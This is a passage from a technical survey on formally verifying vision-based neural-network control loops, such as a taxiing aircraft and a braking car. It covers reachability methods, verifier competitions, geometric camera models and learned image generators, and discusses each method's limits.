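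Starting from the benchmark's usual range of states, all three computed sets shrank towards the centreline and stopped changing after 22 to 26 seconds. The final set contained 661 reachable cells with the baseline, 383 with the one-step method and 240 with the two-step method. All three methods proved that the aircraft converges towards the centre, so the extra precision of the one-step and two-step methods did not change the answer on the standard version of this benchmark.

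### Why a slower controller was easier to verify

For the braking car, only the extra precision made any proof possible. The image generator and the controller together have eight convolutional layers, and they are too large for exact star sets and contain functions other than ReLU. But the car's equations are linear, so Cai and colleagues could add them as a layer and use α,β-CROWN. They divided the states into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed. They ran 5,000 simulations from each cell and found crashes from 3,463 cells. The one-step method verified none of the remaining cells.

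The failure is easiest to see in the cell that looks safest, where the car is about 60 m from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.3 m/s. In one control period of 0.05 seconds, the car travels at most 1.5 cm, which can take it just over the border of the next cell. The analysis then counts that whole cell as reachable, including positions 60 cm further on. After about a hundred steps, or five seconds, it counts the obstacle as reachable too, although a real car at that speed would take more than three minutes to reach it, even without braking.

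The same rounding hides the effect of braking. For every car in a speed cell to leave it within one 0.05-second period, the brakes must remove 0.3 m/s, a deceleration of 6 m/s². With gentler braking, part of the cell remains reachable, so the analysis includes the whole cell again and the imaginary car never slows down.

Unrolling postpones the rounding, so the brakes have longer to act before it. Over three steps, a deceleration of 2 m/s² is enough. The two-step method verified 384 cells and the three-step method 2,669, which left 3,868 unresolved. Cai and colleagues stopped at three steps because the joined network grew with each added step and α,β-CROWN took longer to analyse it.

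Slowing the controller from 20 updates a second to 10 doubled the length of each step, so a three-step analysis rounded only every 0.3 seconds. The share of all cells left unresolved fell from 38.7 per cent to 7.4 per cent, and to 3.5 per cent at 5 updates a second. Control became slightly worse because the car responded later to the camera images. Simulations found crashes from 1.7 per cent more cells at 10 updates a second and from 4.4 per cent more at 5.

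Slowing the controller to make the proof easier therefore changes the car itself. A proof for the car with the slower controller does not cover the car with the faster one, even though the faster controller probably brakes better.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, analysed a taxiing aircraft whose steering responds continuously rather than in separate control steps, which makes unrolling impossible. In each cell, they replaced the network with a simple linear formula plus an error allowance wide enough to cover the difference between the formula and the network. Standard tools for differential equations can handle such a formula.

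The aircraft may leave the cell during the analyzed period, so the formula must hold over a larger region, and finding that region seems to require the reachable set, which is not yet known. The researchers guess the region from simulations, enlarge it, compute the reachable set and check whether the set stays inside. If it does not, they enlarge the region again. The proof also depends on showing that the network never exceeds its error allowance, and some of these checks proved difficult for existing tools.

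### Components that are hard to bound

A rough bound early in the calculation can make all later bounds too loose to be useful, and the tangent is an extreme case. Products of two changing quantities, such as speed times the cosine of the heading in the equations of a simple car, cause a milder version of this problem. The standard linear bounds on a product can be off by as much as the width of one factor's range times the width of the other's, so they are accurate only on small sets. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett compared two ways of bounding such terms. Splitting each term into elementary operations and bounding those separately gave a set 3.3 times smaller than bounding the whole term at once, but took seven times as long.

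*Normalisation layers* subtract the mean of their inputs and divide by the standard deviation. (They are single layers inside a network, not the normalising network at the start of a chain, although networks that redraw images often contain them.) Suppose such a layer receives two pixels, each with a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. Its outputs always lie between −1 and 1. An analysis that bounds the numerator and denominator separately allows the largest difference from the mean, 0.1, to occur with the smallest standard deviation, 0. Typical layers add 0.00001 to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the computed bound is about 32.

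*Batch normalisation* avoids this problem, because a finished network uses a fixed mean and standard deviation from training, which makes the layer linear. The taxiing software's brightness adjustment is also linear, since it only shifts the mean.

*Attention layers*, the central part of a transformer, combine several of these difficulties. They multiply two quantities that depend on the image, turn the products into weights using exponentials and a division, and multiply those weights by a third quantity that also depends on the image. Ladner and colleagues include two vision transformers among their benchmarks. To make these networks tractable, the designers used only two or three layers, with three attention heads in each, and replaced the usual normalisation with batch normalisation. The networks have about 70,000 parameters and classify roughly 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.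 For each image, the verifier must determine whether the classification stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range.

Attention layers do not always prevent a proof. Cai and colleagues also analysed a braking system whose image generator and controller contain two attention layers and 22 convolutional layers. At 10 updates a second, the three-step method verified 5,707 cells and left 7.8 per cent of cells unresolved, almost the same share as for the purely convolutional version.

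One reason is that the joined network has few inputs. It takes a distance, a speed and four latents (inputs that represent changes in the scene), so its first layers process six numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Each further unrolled step adds four latents. The two steps for the taxiing aircraft needed only six inputs in total.

When the input is a full image, a verification tool can run out of memory before it runs out of time. One large image classifier in the competition, VGG-16, takes 150,528 input numbers, and its first layer produces about 3.2 million outputs. A full table of how each output depends on each input would occupy nearly two terabytes, and the largest graphics processor available in the competition had 24 gigabytes of memory. Tools therefore save memory by using the fact that each output of a convolution depends on only a few pixels. This helps less in later layers,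 where each unit depends on a larger part of the image.

### Verifiers for loops without cameras

Most loop verifiers assume that the controller receives the exact state, and the networks they check are small. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools and 12 benchmarks from a competition for such verifiers. For example, the network in a cruise controller has five layers of 20 units, and the one in the simple car has a single layer of 500. The tools differ mainly in how they pass information from the network to the plant. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with polynomials that describe the plant's motion, while CORA uses a kind of curved set for both the network and the plant.

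The report also shows how much a result can depend on how the controller is modeled. Four of the tools assume that the controller holds each command until the next update, as a digital controller does. The fifth, immrax, assumes that the controller responds continuously, which led to different results on two benchmarks.

*Closing the Loop* applies branch and bound to the whole loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between flat surfaces, so the same software can pass linear bounds through both the network and the plant. It first computes a box for each time step, which is fast but discards the relations between variables. Where the boxes are too loose, it carries linear bounds across several steps, expressed in terms of the starting state. It can also split the set of states partway through the run. With the same number of splits, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7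 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett tested CLIPPER on the 12 problems from the 2025 competition, after converting the equations to fixed time steps. The proofs therefore cover the converted equations, and the continuous motion between steps could differ. CLIPPER certified six of the eight problems whose requirements hold, and computed reachable sets for the four whose requirements do not hold. CORA handled eight of the 12, and none of the remaining tools handled more than seven. CLIPPER failed on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and on a docking spacecraft. No controller in the set has more than 512 hidden units. CLIPPER never split on a network unit in these problems, because most of the looseness came from the plant.

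The team also tried CLIPPER on the 3,868 braking cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved. It verified 1,116 of them, but 1,105 of these needed no analysis of the network at all. From those cells, drag alone would stop the car in time even if the controller never braked. Bounding the network added only 11 cells, and 2,752 stayed unresolved. (In *Stochastic World Models*, Akinwande and colleagues present a separate method for vision-based loops, which combines a search for failing runs with forward and backward analysis.)

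*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis to reduce the number of steps over which looseness can build up. The forward analysis computes which states the system can reach from its starting states. The backward analysis computes which earlier states might lead to unsafe ones. If the two sets do not overlap, the system is safe.

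For the simple car, the analysis covered 47 steps forwards and 3 backwards. On the largest version of that benchmark, combining the two directions cut the time from 2,928 seconds to 409. On an easy problem with a cart and a rotating weight, the backward analysis increased the total time from about 2 seconds to more than 6. The method works only with fully connected ReLU networks, so it does not apply directly to a convolutional perception network.

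### Network sizes and the language of the queries

Tools that verify a single network outside a loop can handle much larger networks. One test network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, although some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. In its main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

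A proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong answers and missing counterexamples, and found one for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. The nnenum figure comes from a 2026 version, so it does not show that the earlier taxiing results are wrong, but it is a reason to check them with a second tool. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

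Until recently, the competition's standard query language, VNN-LIB, was awkward to use for chains because version 1.0 could not express a property that involved several networks or several uses of the same one. Engineers worked around this by building everything into one network. For a benchmark based on the taxiing aircraft, ArjomandBigdeli and Bak added a skip connection to a network just so that the query could compare the network's output with its input.

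Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks and nonlinear formulas in one query. An engineer can now declare the normalising network, the perception network and the controller separately and state how they connect. All the main-track benchmarks in 2026 came with a version in the new format, and four others came only in that format. Tools handled most of these queries. When a query contained something a tool did not support, the tool used the old-format version if there was one. The new format does not remove dependency loss, because a tool that bounds each network separately still loses the relations between them.

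## Proofs that model the camera by geometry

Optics determines where each point of a scene lands in an image, so an analyst who knows the scene exactly can replace the camera with a formula in the proof. The guarantee then covers every image the formula allows.

The usual formula describes a *pinhole camera*. A point that is s metres to one side of the camera's axis and d metres ahead appears F × s/d pixels from the middle of the image, where F depends on the lens and the sensor. If the taxiing aircraft is 3 m to the right of the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the right edge of the runway is 7 m to its right and the left edge is 13 m to its left. With F equal to 100, the edges at a distance of 20 m appear 35 pixels to the right of the middle and 65 pixels to the left. If the aircraft moves 20 cm sideways, both edges shift by one pixel.

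### A runway camera written as a network

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, used this geometry for an aircraft that lands by camera. The images are black and white and show only the two edge lines of a runway. They wrote the camera as a ReLU network with weights worked out by hand, so that they could join it to the controller and check the combined network with an ordinary verifier.

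The pinhole formula divides by distance, but a ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore changed coordinates. They describe the aircraft by where the two ends of a runway line appear in the image, rather than by its position and pitch. This moves the division into the aircraft's equations of motion, so the network only has to draw a straight line between two given points.

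To draw the line, the network checks whether it crosses any of the four edges of each pixel. The line crosses an edge if the line's ends lie on opposite sides of the edge and the edge's ends lie on opposite sides of the line. A ReLU network can check each condition exactly by comparing the signs of two numbers. Two numbers a and b have the same sign when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |a| is ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The test takes 68 ReLU units per pixel, so a 16 by 16 pixel image needs 17,408 units for each runway line, compared with 256 in the controller.

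To turn a question about the loop into questions about this joined network, the method divides the states into cells and follows the aircraft from the centre of each one. An aircraft elsewhere in the cell starts from a slightly different state and may receive a different command, so the method allows for both differences when it works out which cells the aircraft could enter next. It then looks for the largest variation in the command, μ, at which the aircraft still avoids the unsafe states. The verifier checks in every cell that the command never differs by more than μ from the command at the centre. If all the checks succeed, the loop is safe. If one fails, the algorithm reports the system as unsafe, although the failed check only leaves that cell unresolved.

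In the experiment, a simulated aircraft flew at 25 m/s and the controller set its pitch rate ten times a second. The grid had 4,096 cells. Testing each value of μ took 2,000 to 7,000 seconds, and the largest acceptable value was 1.1 radians per second, or 63 degrees per second. The network checks averaged 76 seconds per cell, timed on the first 500 cells and 100 random ones. At that rate, the full grid would take about 86 hours.

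Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller met the requirement, but the requirement was modest. For 20 steps, or two seconds of flight, the aircraft had to avoid one region, about 200 m up and 800 m along the runway axis with the nose pitched by 57 degrees. The analysis did not establish that the aircraft lands on the runway.

### Positions that give the same picture

A digital camera does not register very small movements. In the example above, a point 20 m ahead stays in the same pixel while the camera moves sideways within a 20 cm range. If every corner of every object stays in its pixel, the whole image stays the same, and so does the network's command.

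In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues call a set of positions from which the camera takes the same image an *image-invariant region*. The analyst only has to run the network once per region, and the proof needs no bounds on the network, however large or complicated.

The tool AirVerif works on scenes made of coloured triangles. It splits the starting positions into image-invariant regions, runs the network on one image from each, and moves each region according to the resulting command. If a region touches a triangle at any point as it moves, the vehicle can collide. Otherwise the tool splits the moved region again and continues until every region has reached the target. The vehicle must move forward by a minimum amount at each step, so the procedure always ends, and in principle it always gives the right answer.

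In practice, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. Each corner of a triangle also adds pixel boundaries, so a more detailed scene has smaller regions. The researchers tested the tool on a model of a road-following drone with a 49-by-49-pixel colour camera and three commands: left, straight and right. The drone started somewhere in a cube 1 cm wide and flew about 10 m. Within 30 minutes, the basic procedure proved safety only in the two simplest safe scenes, which had 36 and 39 edges.

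A second version groups regions that lead to the same command and encloses them in one larger shape. If that shape hits an obstacle, the tool traces the collision back to check whether any real starting position leads to it. This version took up to 40 minutes to settle scenes with several hundred edges. In a scene with 786 edges, it could prove safety only after the researchers cut the starting cube to a quarter of its volume. Even the full cube was only 1 cm wide, and a cubic metre of starting positions contains a million cubes of that size.

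The regions also helped find failures. In seven of nine scenes, a search that moved whole regions found at least one collision, while random simulation found none in 30 minutes.

### Ranges of colour

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, replaces exact images with *interval images* to handle more detailed scenes. An interval image gives each pixel a range of colours that includes the pixel's colour in every picture from a set of camera positions.

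The ranges must account for which object is in front. In the paper's worked example, a red triangle stands in front of a green one on a white background. One pixel shows the red triangle from every camera position in the set, at a depth of 10 to 10.5. The green triangle's depth is always at least 20, so it is hidden at that pixel, and the pixel's range contains only red. Another pixel is near the red triangle's edge, and from some positions the triangle doesn't cover it. That pixel's range must include red, green, white and every mixture of them.

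The new tool, CamVerif, passes the interval image to α,β-CROWN to determine which of the three commands the network could give. CamVerif then follows each possible command and divides the positions more finely only when it finds a collision that may not be real. In a scene of buildings with 5,187 edges, AirVerif had found 22 image-invariant regions after more than nine hours and had not finished. CamVerif computed the interval image of the starting cube in three minutes and proved the scene safe in 48 minutes.

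CamVerif also completed proofs for two street scenes built from map data, with 68,400 and 95,850 edges, in a little over three days each. These two proofs provide very little information about the network. In the first scene, the interval images never ruled out any commands, so the analysis followed all three at every step. It found no collision on any path, which means the drone would have been safe with any network. In the second scene, the images ruled out five commands across 397 regions. The average over all the scenes was about 36 per cent of commands ruled out.

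Longer flights were harder to verify. When the researchers moved the target 25.5 m away in three outdoor scenes, the tool reached no answer in 20 hours. The result also depends on the size of the starting cube. In one scene with 39 edges, the drone flew safely from every position in a 1 cm cube, but a 3 cm cube with the same corner contained a position that led to a crash.

Both tools assume that the camera always points in the same direction. The taxiing aircraft turns as it steers, so neither tool could analyse it without an extension.

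### Moving each object separately

Estornell and colleagues allow rotation by describing how each object moves within the image. Their main example is Acrobot, a standard control problem with two arms joined end to end. The first arm rotates about a fixed pivot, and the second rotates about the joint, which moves with the first arm.

The method splits the picture into a background and one layer for each arm. Each layer has a *mask* that is 1 where the arm covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere. As the first arm turns from 45 to 50 degrees, for example, a pixel near its edge may change from background to arm. An existing tool, DeepG, finds two linear functions of the angle that bound the pixel's value from below and above throughout this range, and does the same for the mask.

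The layers then have to go back together. At each pixel, the combined image is

(arm colour × mask) + (whatever lies behind × (1 − mask))

and the method applies this once for each arm. Linear bound propagation carries the pixel bounds through the blending, the controller and the plant, and produces a box that contains every possible next state. The next step starts from that box.

The researchers tested three tasks: Acrobot, Pendulum (a single arm that the controller swings upright) and CartPole (a cart that balances a pole). The controllers were fully connected networks with six layers, and the largest images were 100 by 100 pixels in colour. The following times cover only bounding the image, not the controller or the plant.

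| Task | 10 × 10 pixels | 50 × 50 pixels | 100 × 100 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 0.12 s | 1.13 s | 4.32 s |
| CartPole | 2.48 s | 5.96 s | 17.28 s |
| Acrobot | 2.34 s | 6.03 s | 26.20 s |

The computed sets stayed useful for several steps in all three tasks and then loosened, most visibly for Acrobot's second arm. Restarting from a box at each step loses dependencies between variables. For Acrobot, the bounds also loosened faster with 100-by-100 images than with smaller ones. The researchers trained a separate controller for each image size, so the cause may be that the controller for large images behaves less predictably, rather than the image size.

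The approach works only if the scene separates cleanly into moving parts, which is easy in a simulator that draws two bars on a plain background but much harder on a road.

### Bounding a rendered three-dimensional scene

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer description of the world, called a *Gaussian splat* scene. Software builds the scene by fitting hundreds of thousands of soft, partly transparent coloured blobs to photographs of a place. A renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends their colours, starting with the nearest. *Abstract Rendering* computes the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take while the camera moves or turns within given limits.

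Sorting the blobs by distance is a problem when the camera's position is uncertain, because several blobs might each be the nearest and a simple analysis counts all of them as if they were in front together. The computed colour can then turn white where no real image is white. Li and colleagues replaced the sorting with comparisons between pairs, in which one blob dims another only if it is closer to the camera. Both calculations give the same picture when the camera's position is known. In a test with three blobs and an uncertain position, the upper bound on one pixel's red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

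Bounds on full scenes are much looser. For a simulated airport with 878,217 blobs, the method took 20 minutes to bound one image of 160 by 160 pixels. The average gap between a pixel's upper and lower colour bounds was 0.64, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. At least one pixel had a gap of 1.72, so the bounds hardly restricted its colour. Randomly sampled camera positions gave an average gap of only 0.07.

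Smaller sets of camera positions give tighter bounds. But at 20 minutes per image, computing one image for each of the 16,384 taxiing cells would take about 228 days on a single machine, not counting the time to analyze the network.

The method was up to 14 times faster than the interval images of Habeeb and colleagues on scenes that both could handle, and it allows the camera to rotate. But interval images often gave tighter average bounds when the camera could move further.

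Using a splat scene also makes the proof depend on a learned model again. The bounds hold for every image rendered from the blobs, but the blobs are only an estimate of how the real place looked under the lighting in the photographs.

### Assumptions that can be inspected

Proofs that use the other geometric models work from the camera model directly, with no learned component in between. However, these models leave out most of what makes real images vary. The landing model has no grass, shadows or shades of grey. The triangle scenes have fixed colours and stationary objects, so they exclude clouds, rain and other traffic. Someone also has to build each scene, although map data and reconstruction from photographs can provide part of it.

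Image-invariant regions also assume a camera without noise. A real sensor rarely produces exactly the same image twice, even when it stands still, so running the network once per region would not be enough. An interval image could allow for noise by widening each pixel's range, but this would loosen the bounds.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that their model leaves out noise, but they defend modeling the camera explicitly. They argue that researchers have tested learned substitutes for the camera only on samples, so nobody knows which images these substitutes omit. Physical camera models can be used to verify vision systems even if they are a poor basis for design. An engineer can read the assumption that the runway is two straight lines and check whether it is true.

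Later work from the same group spells out its assumptions in more detail. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, model flat objects of known shape, such as traffic signs and runway markings. They use the model both to train a perception network and to prove a limit on its error. They test the network on a grid of camera positions and orientations and record the largest error, E. Let s be the grid spacing, and let a be the largest distance between two camera positions that give the same image. If LG and LP are the Lipschitz constants of the camera model and the perception network, the error anywhere in the range is at most

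E + (s + a) × (1 + LG × LP)

The second term covers the gaps between grid points, where both the true position and the estimate can change. A finer grid makes this term smaller, but the camera has six coordinates, three for position and three for orientation, so halving the spacing requires 64 times as many images.

This supplies the proven error limit that the formulas for the whole loop need, provided that the object is fully in view, no two clearly different positions give the same image, and the number of wrong pixels does not exceed a fixed maximum. An added detection stage extends the guarantee to scenes with other objects. In a test with a real event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full pictures, the error in the estimated position relative to a traffic sign stayed within the proven limit.

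The guarantee applies to black-and-white images of the object. An earlier step has to produce these from the camera's output, and glare, shadow or dirt on the sign can make that step fail. The theorem assumes the resulting image is within the pixel budget, so an engineer has to establish this separately for the conditions the vehicle will operate in.

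## Proofs that replace the camera with a learned image generator

A geometric camera model requires someone to describe every object in the scene. If recorded images are available, a network can learn the relation between state and image instead. Researchers record images together with the state at which the camera took each one, and train a generator g to produce a similar image from the same state. Many images can belong to one state, so g usually also takes a few latents for whatever the state does not determine. The generator then takes the camera's place in the loop:

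next state = f(x, C(P(g(x, z))))

z is the list of latents. Every part of this formula is known, so verification software can join g, P and C into one network and bound its output. For the taxiing aircraft, the joined network has four inputs (position, heading and two latents), while the perception network alone has 128. The analyst no longer has to define which images show a runway, because the proof covers every image g produces when each latent varies within a chosen range.

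### A generator for the runway

Katz and colleagues developed this method on the taxiing aircraft in 2021. They collected 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 m from the centreline and its heading up to 30 degrees off. They used these images to train a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a state and two random latents into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the simulator or the generator. Training improves the two networks against each other until the generated images are hard to tell from the simulator images. The latents were meant to represent the aircraft's place along the runway, which affects details such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

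This first generator contained convolutional layers, but most verification tools required fully connected networks. The team therefore trained a smaller ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy the generator's output. They also trained a network of this kind directly against the discriminator, but it produced only views of the gaps between the dashes. This common failure, called *mode collapse*, occurs when a generator produces only a few kinds of image that pass as real.

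Using the copied generator, they bounded the steering angle in each cell of the 128 by 128 grid, over every state in the cell and all latents in the range. From the benchmark's usual starting states, the reachable set settled around the centreline after 16 seconds. When Cai and colleagues reran the method, the set took 22 seconds to settle.

Verification software is now regularly tested on joined networks of this kind. The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a generator that produces an image from a distance and four latents, joined to a network that estimates the distance from that image.

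### Measuring what the generator leaves out

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply when the camera captures an image that the generator cannot produce. Generating unrealistic images is less serious, because it adds cases that the controller has to handle without making the proof unsound.

Katz and colleagues therefore measured the generator's *recall*. For each training image o, taken at state x, they computed

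distance = the smallest |g(x, z) − o| over all latents z in the range

where the bars stand for the square root of the summed squares of the pixel differences. Recall at a distance r is the share of training images that have a generated image within r. Verification software can solve this minimisation too, so the result does not depend on trying latents at random.

Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1, but the differences were usually spread over the whole image. The copied generator's worst match differed from the real image only by a slight shift in the angle of an edge line, while the collapsed generator's worst match lacked large parts of a centreline dash. The measure therefore detects a generator that omits a whole kind of view.

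The recall test is less useful for showing whether a small mismatch matters. Julian and colleagues had steered the same network off the taxiway by changing each pixel by at most 2.8 per cent of the brightness range. Over 128 pixels, that is a distance of at most 0.32. A real image could lie that close to a generated one and still produce a harmful difference in steering. Julian and colleagues searched for the most damaging pattern of changes, and a generator's errors need not follow that pattern, but a short distance does not rule it out. The recall test also used the training images, so it gives no information about other runways or weather.

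### One image for each state

Latents widen the set of images that a proof has to cover, and their ranges are hard to choose when they have no physical meaning. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes them. Its *world model*, a network that has learned to produce the observations of some environment, is deterministic, so it produces exactly one image for each state.

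The image generator was trained on 10,000 pairs of states and images for each task, with penalties for two kinds of error. The first was the pixel difference between the real and generated images, with extra weight on dark pixels because the objects that mattered were mostly darker than the background. The second was the difference between the controller's commands on the two images. This second penalty helps the surrogate loop behave like the real one, but it also ties the generator to a particular controller, so an engineer who retrains the controller would have to check the generator again.

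The team compared this model with a GAN on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, swinging up a pendulum and braking before an obstacle. The model's squared pixel error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than the GAN's, and the commands computed from its images were 1.6 to 16.9 times closer to those from real images. With the same verifier and starting boxes, its reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller. In one experiment with the hill-climbing car, the GAN's reachable sets grew to cover the entire state space, so the verifier could not prove for any starting cell that the car succeeds.

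Removing the latents did not make the image networks easy to bound. For starting boxes one-hundredth as wide as the full range, the networks caused on average 36 to 62 per cent of the looseness, depending on the task. For boxes one-tenth as wide, they caused 83 to 96 per cent. Smaller boxes help, but halving every variable's range turns one four-variable box into 16. On the cart and pole, splitting this way left 21.88 per cent of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds. Geng and colleagues cut that to 8.18 per cent by splitting only the variable that most affects the controller's later commands. The cart's speed, for example, is not visible in the current image but changes where the cart appears in the next one. In a harder version of the braking task, with uncertain brakes, 55.55 per cent remained undecided.

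The sets are smaller partly because the proof covers fewer images: the deterministic model represents only one image at each state, while a GAN with latents represents many. One is enough in these four tasks because their simulators draw a single image for each state. On a real runway, the same position looks different in sun and in shade. A model trained to minimise squared pixel error on both would tend towards their average, an evenly grey runway that the camera may never record. The team names large lighting changes and cluttered backgrounds as likely difficulties.

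### Latents with a physical meaning

*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, 2025) argues that the latent variables of learned world models do not correspond directly to physical quantities, which limits their use in safety verification.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, grouped latents by driving command to give them meaning. They trained one network to compress simulated driving images into a few latents and a second, the generator, to rebuild the images from them. They then marked out the region of latents that came from left turns, for example, and checked whether the controller steers left for every image rebuilt from that region. Engineers can easily interpret the result. But the generator does not take position or speed as input, and each check covers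 only one command, so the method does not establish where the car ends up.

In *Stochastic World Models*, Akinwande and colleagues (2026) kept the state as an input and made each latent a physical quantity with a known range. For the braking car with colour images, the only latent was the sun's angle above the horizon, from 0 to 90 degrees. The proof therefore covers a set of conditions that an engineer can describe in words.

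The generator turns the state into a coarse picture, then enlarges it in stages. The latent is used only near the end, to rescale and shift whole layers of the picture, so the state controls the shapes in the image and the latent controls their appearance. This works well for overall brightness but is probably a cruder way to reproduce the shadows that lengthen as the sun sinks. Apart from one product of two varying quantities, the generator uses only operations for which standard verifiers already compute tight bounds.

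The training data came from 240 runs, totalling 13,056 frames, in one town of the driving simulator CARLA. The sun stayed at a fixed height during each run. The model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds. On frames from held-out runs, its typical pixel error was 12 per cent of the brightness range, compared with 19 per cent for the GAN that Cai and colleagues had used for colour images, which has 3.86 million parameters. On a measure of similarity in local patterns, where identical images score 1, the new model scored 0.823 and the GAN 0.489.

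That comparison somewhat favours the new model, because it was given the actual height of the sun for every frame, while the GAN's latents were fixed at the centre of their range. In a fairer test on the taxiing images, a world model with 50,000 parameters had an error of 3.7 per cent. The generator of Katz and colleagues had an error of 4.1 per cent, even though it has 232,000 parameters and was trained on the test frames.

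### Several analyses in sequence

Akinwande and colleagues also built a procedure that first applies methods that need little computation, then uses more demanding ones only on the cells that remain. It works on the braking benchmark's grid of 10,000 cells.

The software first attempts *falsification* by sampling thousands of starting states and latents in each cell, running the loop, and repeating any crash in more precise arithmetic to confirm it.

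*Forward analysis* then bounds the states reachable from each remaining cell, one step at a time. If the bounds are too loose, the software adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds and splits the cell into up to 36 smaller cells, or 144 in three difficult cases. The next method, *symbolic analysis*, unrolls several steps and bounds them together.

*Backward analysis* works back from the obstacle to find the states from which the car could hit it. The proof only has to show that the forward set contains none of these states at some intermediate step. Suppose the forward analysis shows that the car is moving at no more than 10 m/s and is still more than 21 m from the obstacle. In this benchmark, the car loses 2.53 m/s every second even without braking, so it stops within about 20 m. The proof therefore needs no further bounds on the images or the network.

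The team ran the procedure on two versions of the benchmark. For grey images, they used the GAN that Cai and colleagues had released. For colour images, they used their own world model because the earlier GAN made the problem too large for their graphics processor's memory.

| Outcome | Grey images, GAN | Colour images, world model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsified | 3,464 cells | 3,498 cells |
| Verified by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
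| Verified after adjusting bounds and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| Computing time on one graphics processor | 1,043 hours | 550 hours |

On grey images, the procedure verified 6,536 cells and settled all 3,868 that the earlier study had left unresolved. Those 3,868 cells took about 1,030 of the 1,043 hours. On colour images, it resolved nearly 82 per cent of the grid. Almost all the remaining cells are ones the software has not yet analysed, and the team estimates that finishing would take about 3,600 hours in total.

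### How many cells depend on the network

These totals include many cells where the network makes no difference. By a calculation from the benchmark's equations, a car that never braked would still stop in time from every state in about 3,780 cells. In about 3,310 other cells, even full braking, which slows the car by 7.93 m/s every second, would not stop it in time from at least some states. The controller can therefore change the outcome in only about 2,900 of the 10,000 cells.

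Backward analysis verified 3,774 grey cells, including all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had verified. The car needs no brakes in almost the same number of cells as the 3,774, which suggests that these proofs rely on drag and contain little or no information about the network. The other 2,762 verified cells were harder because the proof had to show that the network brakes soon enough.

The same calculation makes the colour result look less complete. If the resolved cells include all those where the network makes no difference, which should be the easiest to resolve, the procedure has so far resolved about 1,090 of the 2,900 cells that depend on the network, or 37 per cent.

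The colour result is also limited to a convolutional perception network that the team trained for the purpose, and does not cover the attention network in the original benchmark. To compare the two types of network, the team gave each of three networks about ten hours of computing time, starting from the same block of cells.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
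| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The largest network judged distance more than twice as accurately as the other two but was by far the hardest to verify. Choosing the network with the most verified cells would therefore mean choosing a less accurate one. Size is not the only thing that makes a network hard to verify, since the attention network yielded fewer than half as many verified cells as the convolutional one despite similar size and accuracy.

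### The range of the latents

The proof covers only the images that the generator produces from latents within a set range. In the taxiing study, images often had visible faults when the latents were near the limits of their range, so Katz and colleagues reduced it from ±1 to ±0.8. This removed 36 per cent of the possible pairs of latents, along with any realistic images that only those pairs produce. The team checked for this loss with their recall measure and found no significant drop.

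The braking study restricted the generator's latents much more. Cai and colleagues trained their generator with four latents drawn from a standard normal distribution, but their proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01 for each. The chance that four random draws all fall within that range is about four in a billion. Within it, the generator produces nearly the same image every time for a given distance, so the proof covers little more variation than one with a deterministic model.

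The grey-image result of 2026 uses the same generator and the same range. It gives an answer for every cell but covers only a very narrow set of images, and the generator reproduces CARLA's frames poorly (its pattern score is only 0.449). The colour result is incomplete, but it covers a full range of sun heights with more faithful images, so it is arguably more useful. Cai and colleagues expect wider ranges or more latents to require faster verification methods.

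When latents have physical meanings, such as the sun's height, an engineer can see from the list that rain, fog, a dirty lens and a second car are missing. Nobody can tell which conditions a range of ±0.01 on four unnamed latents leaves out.

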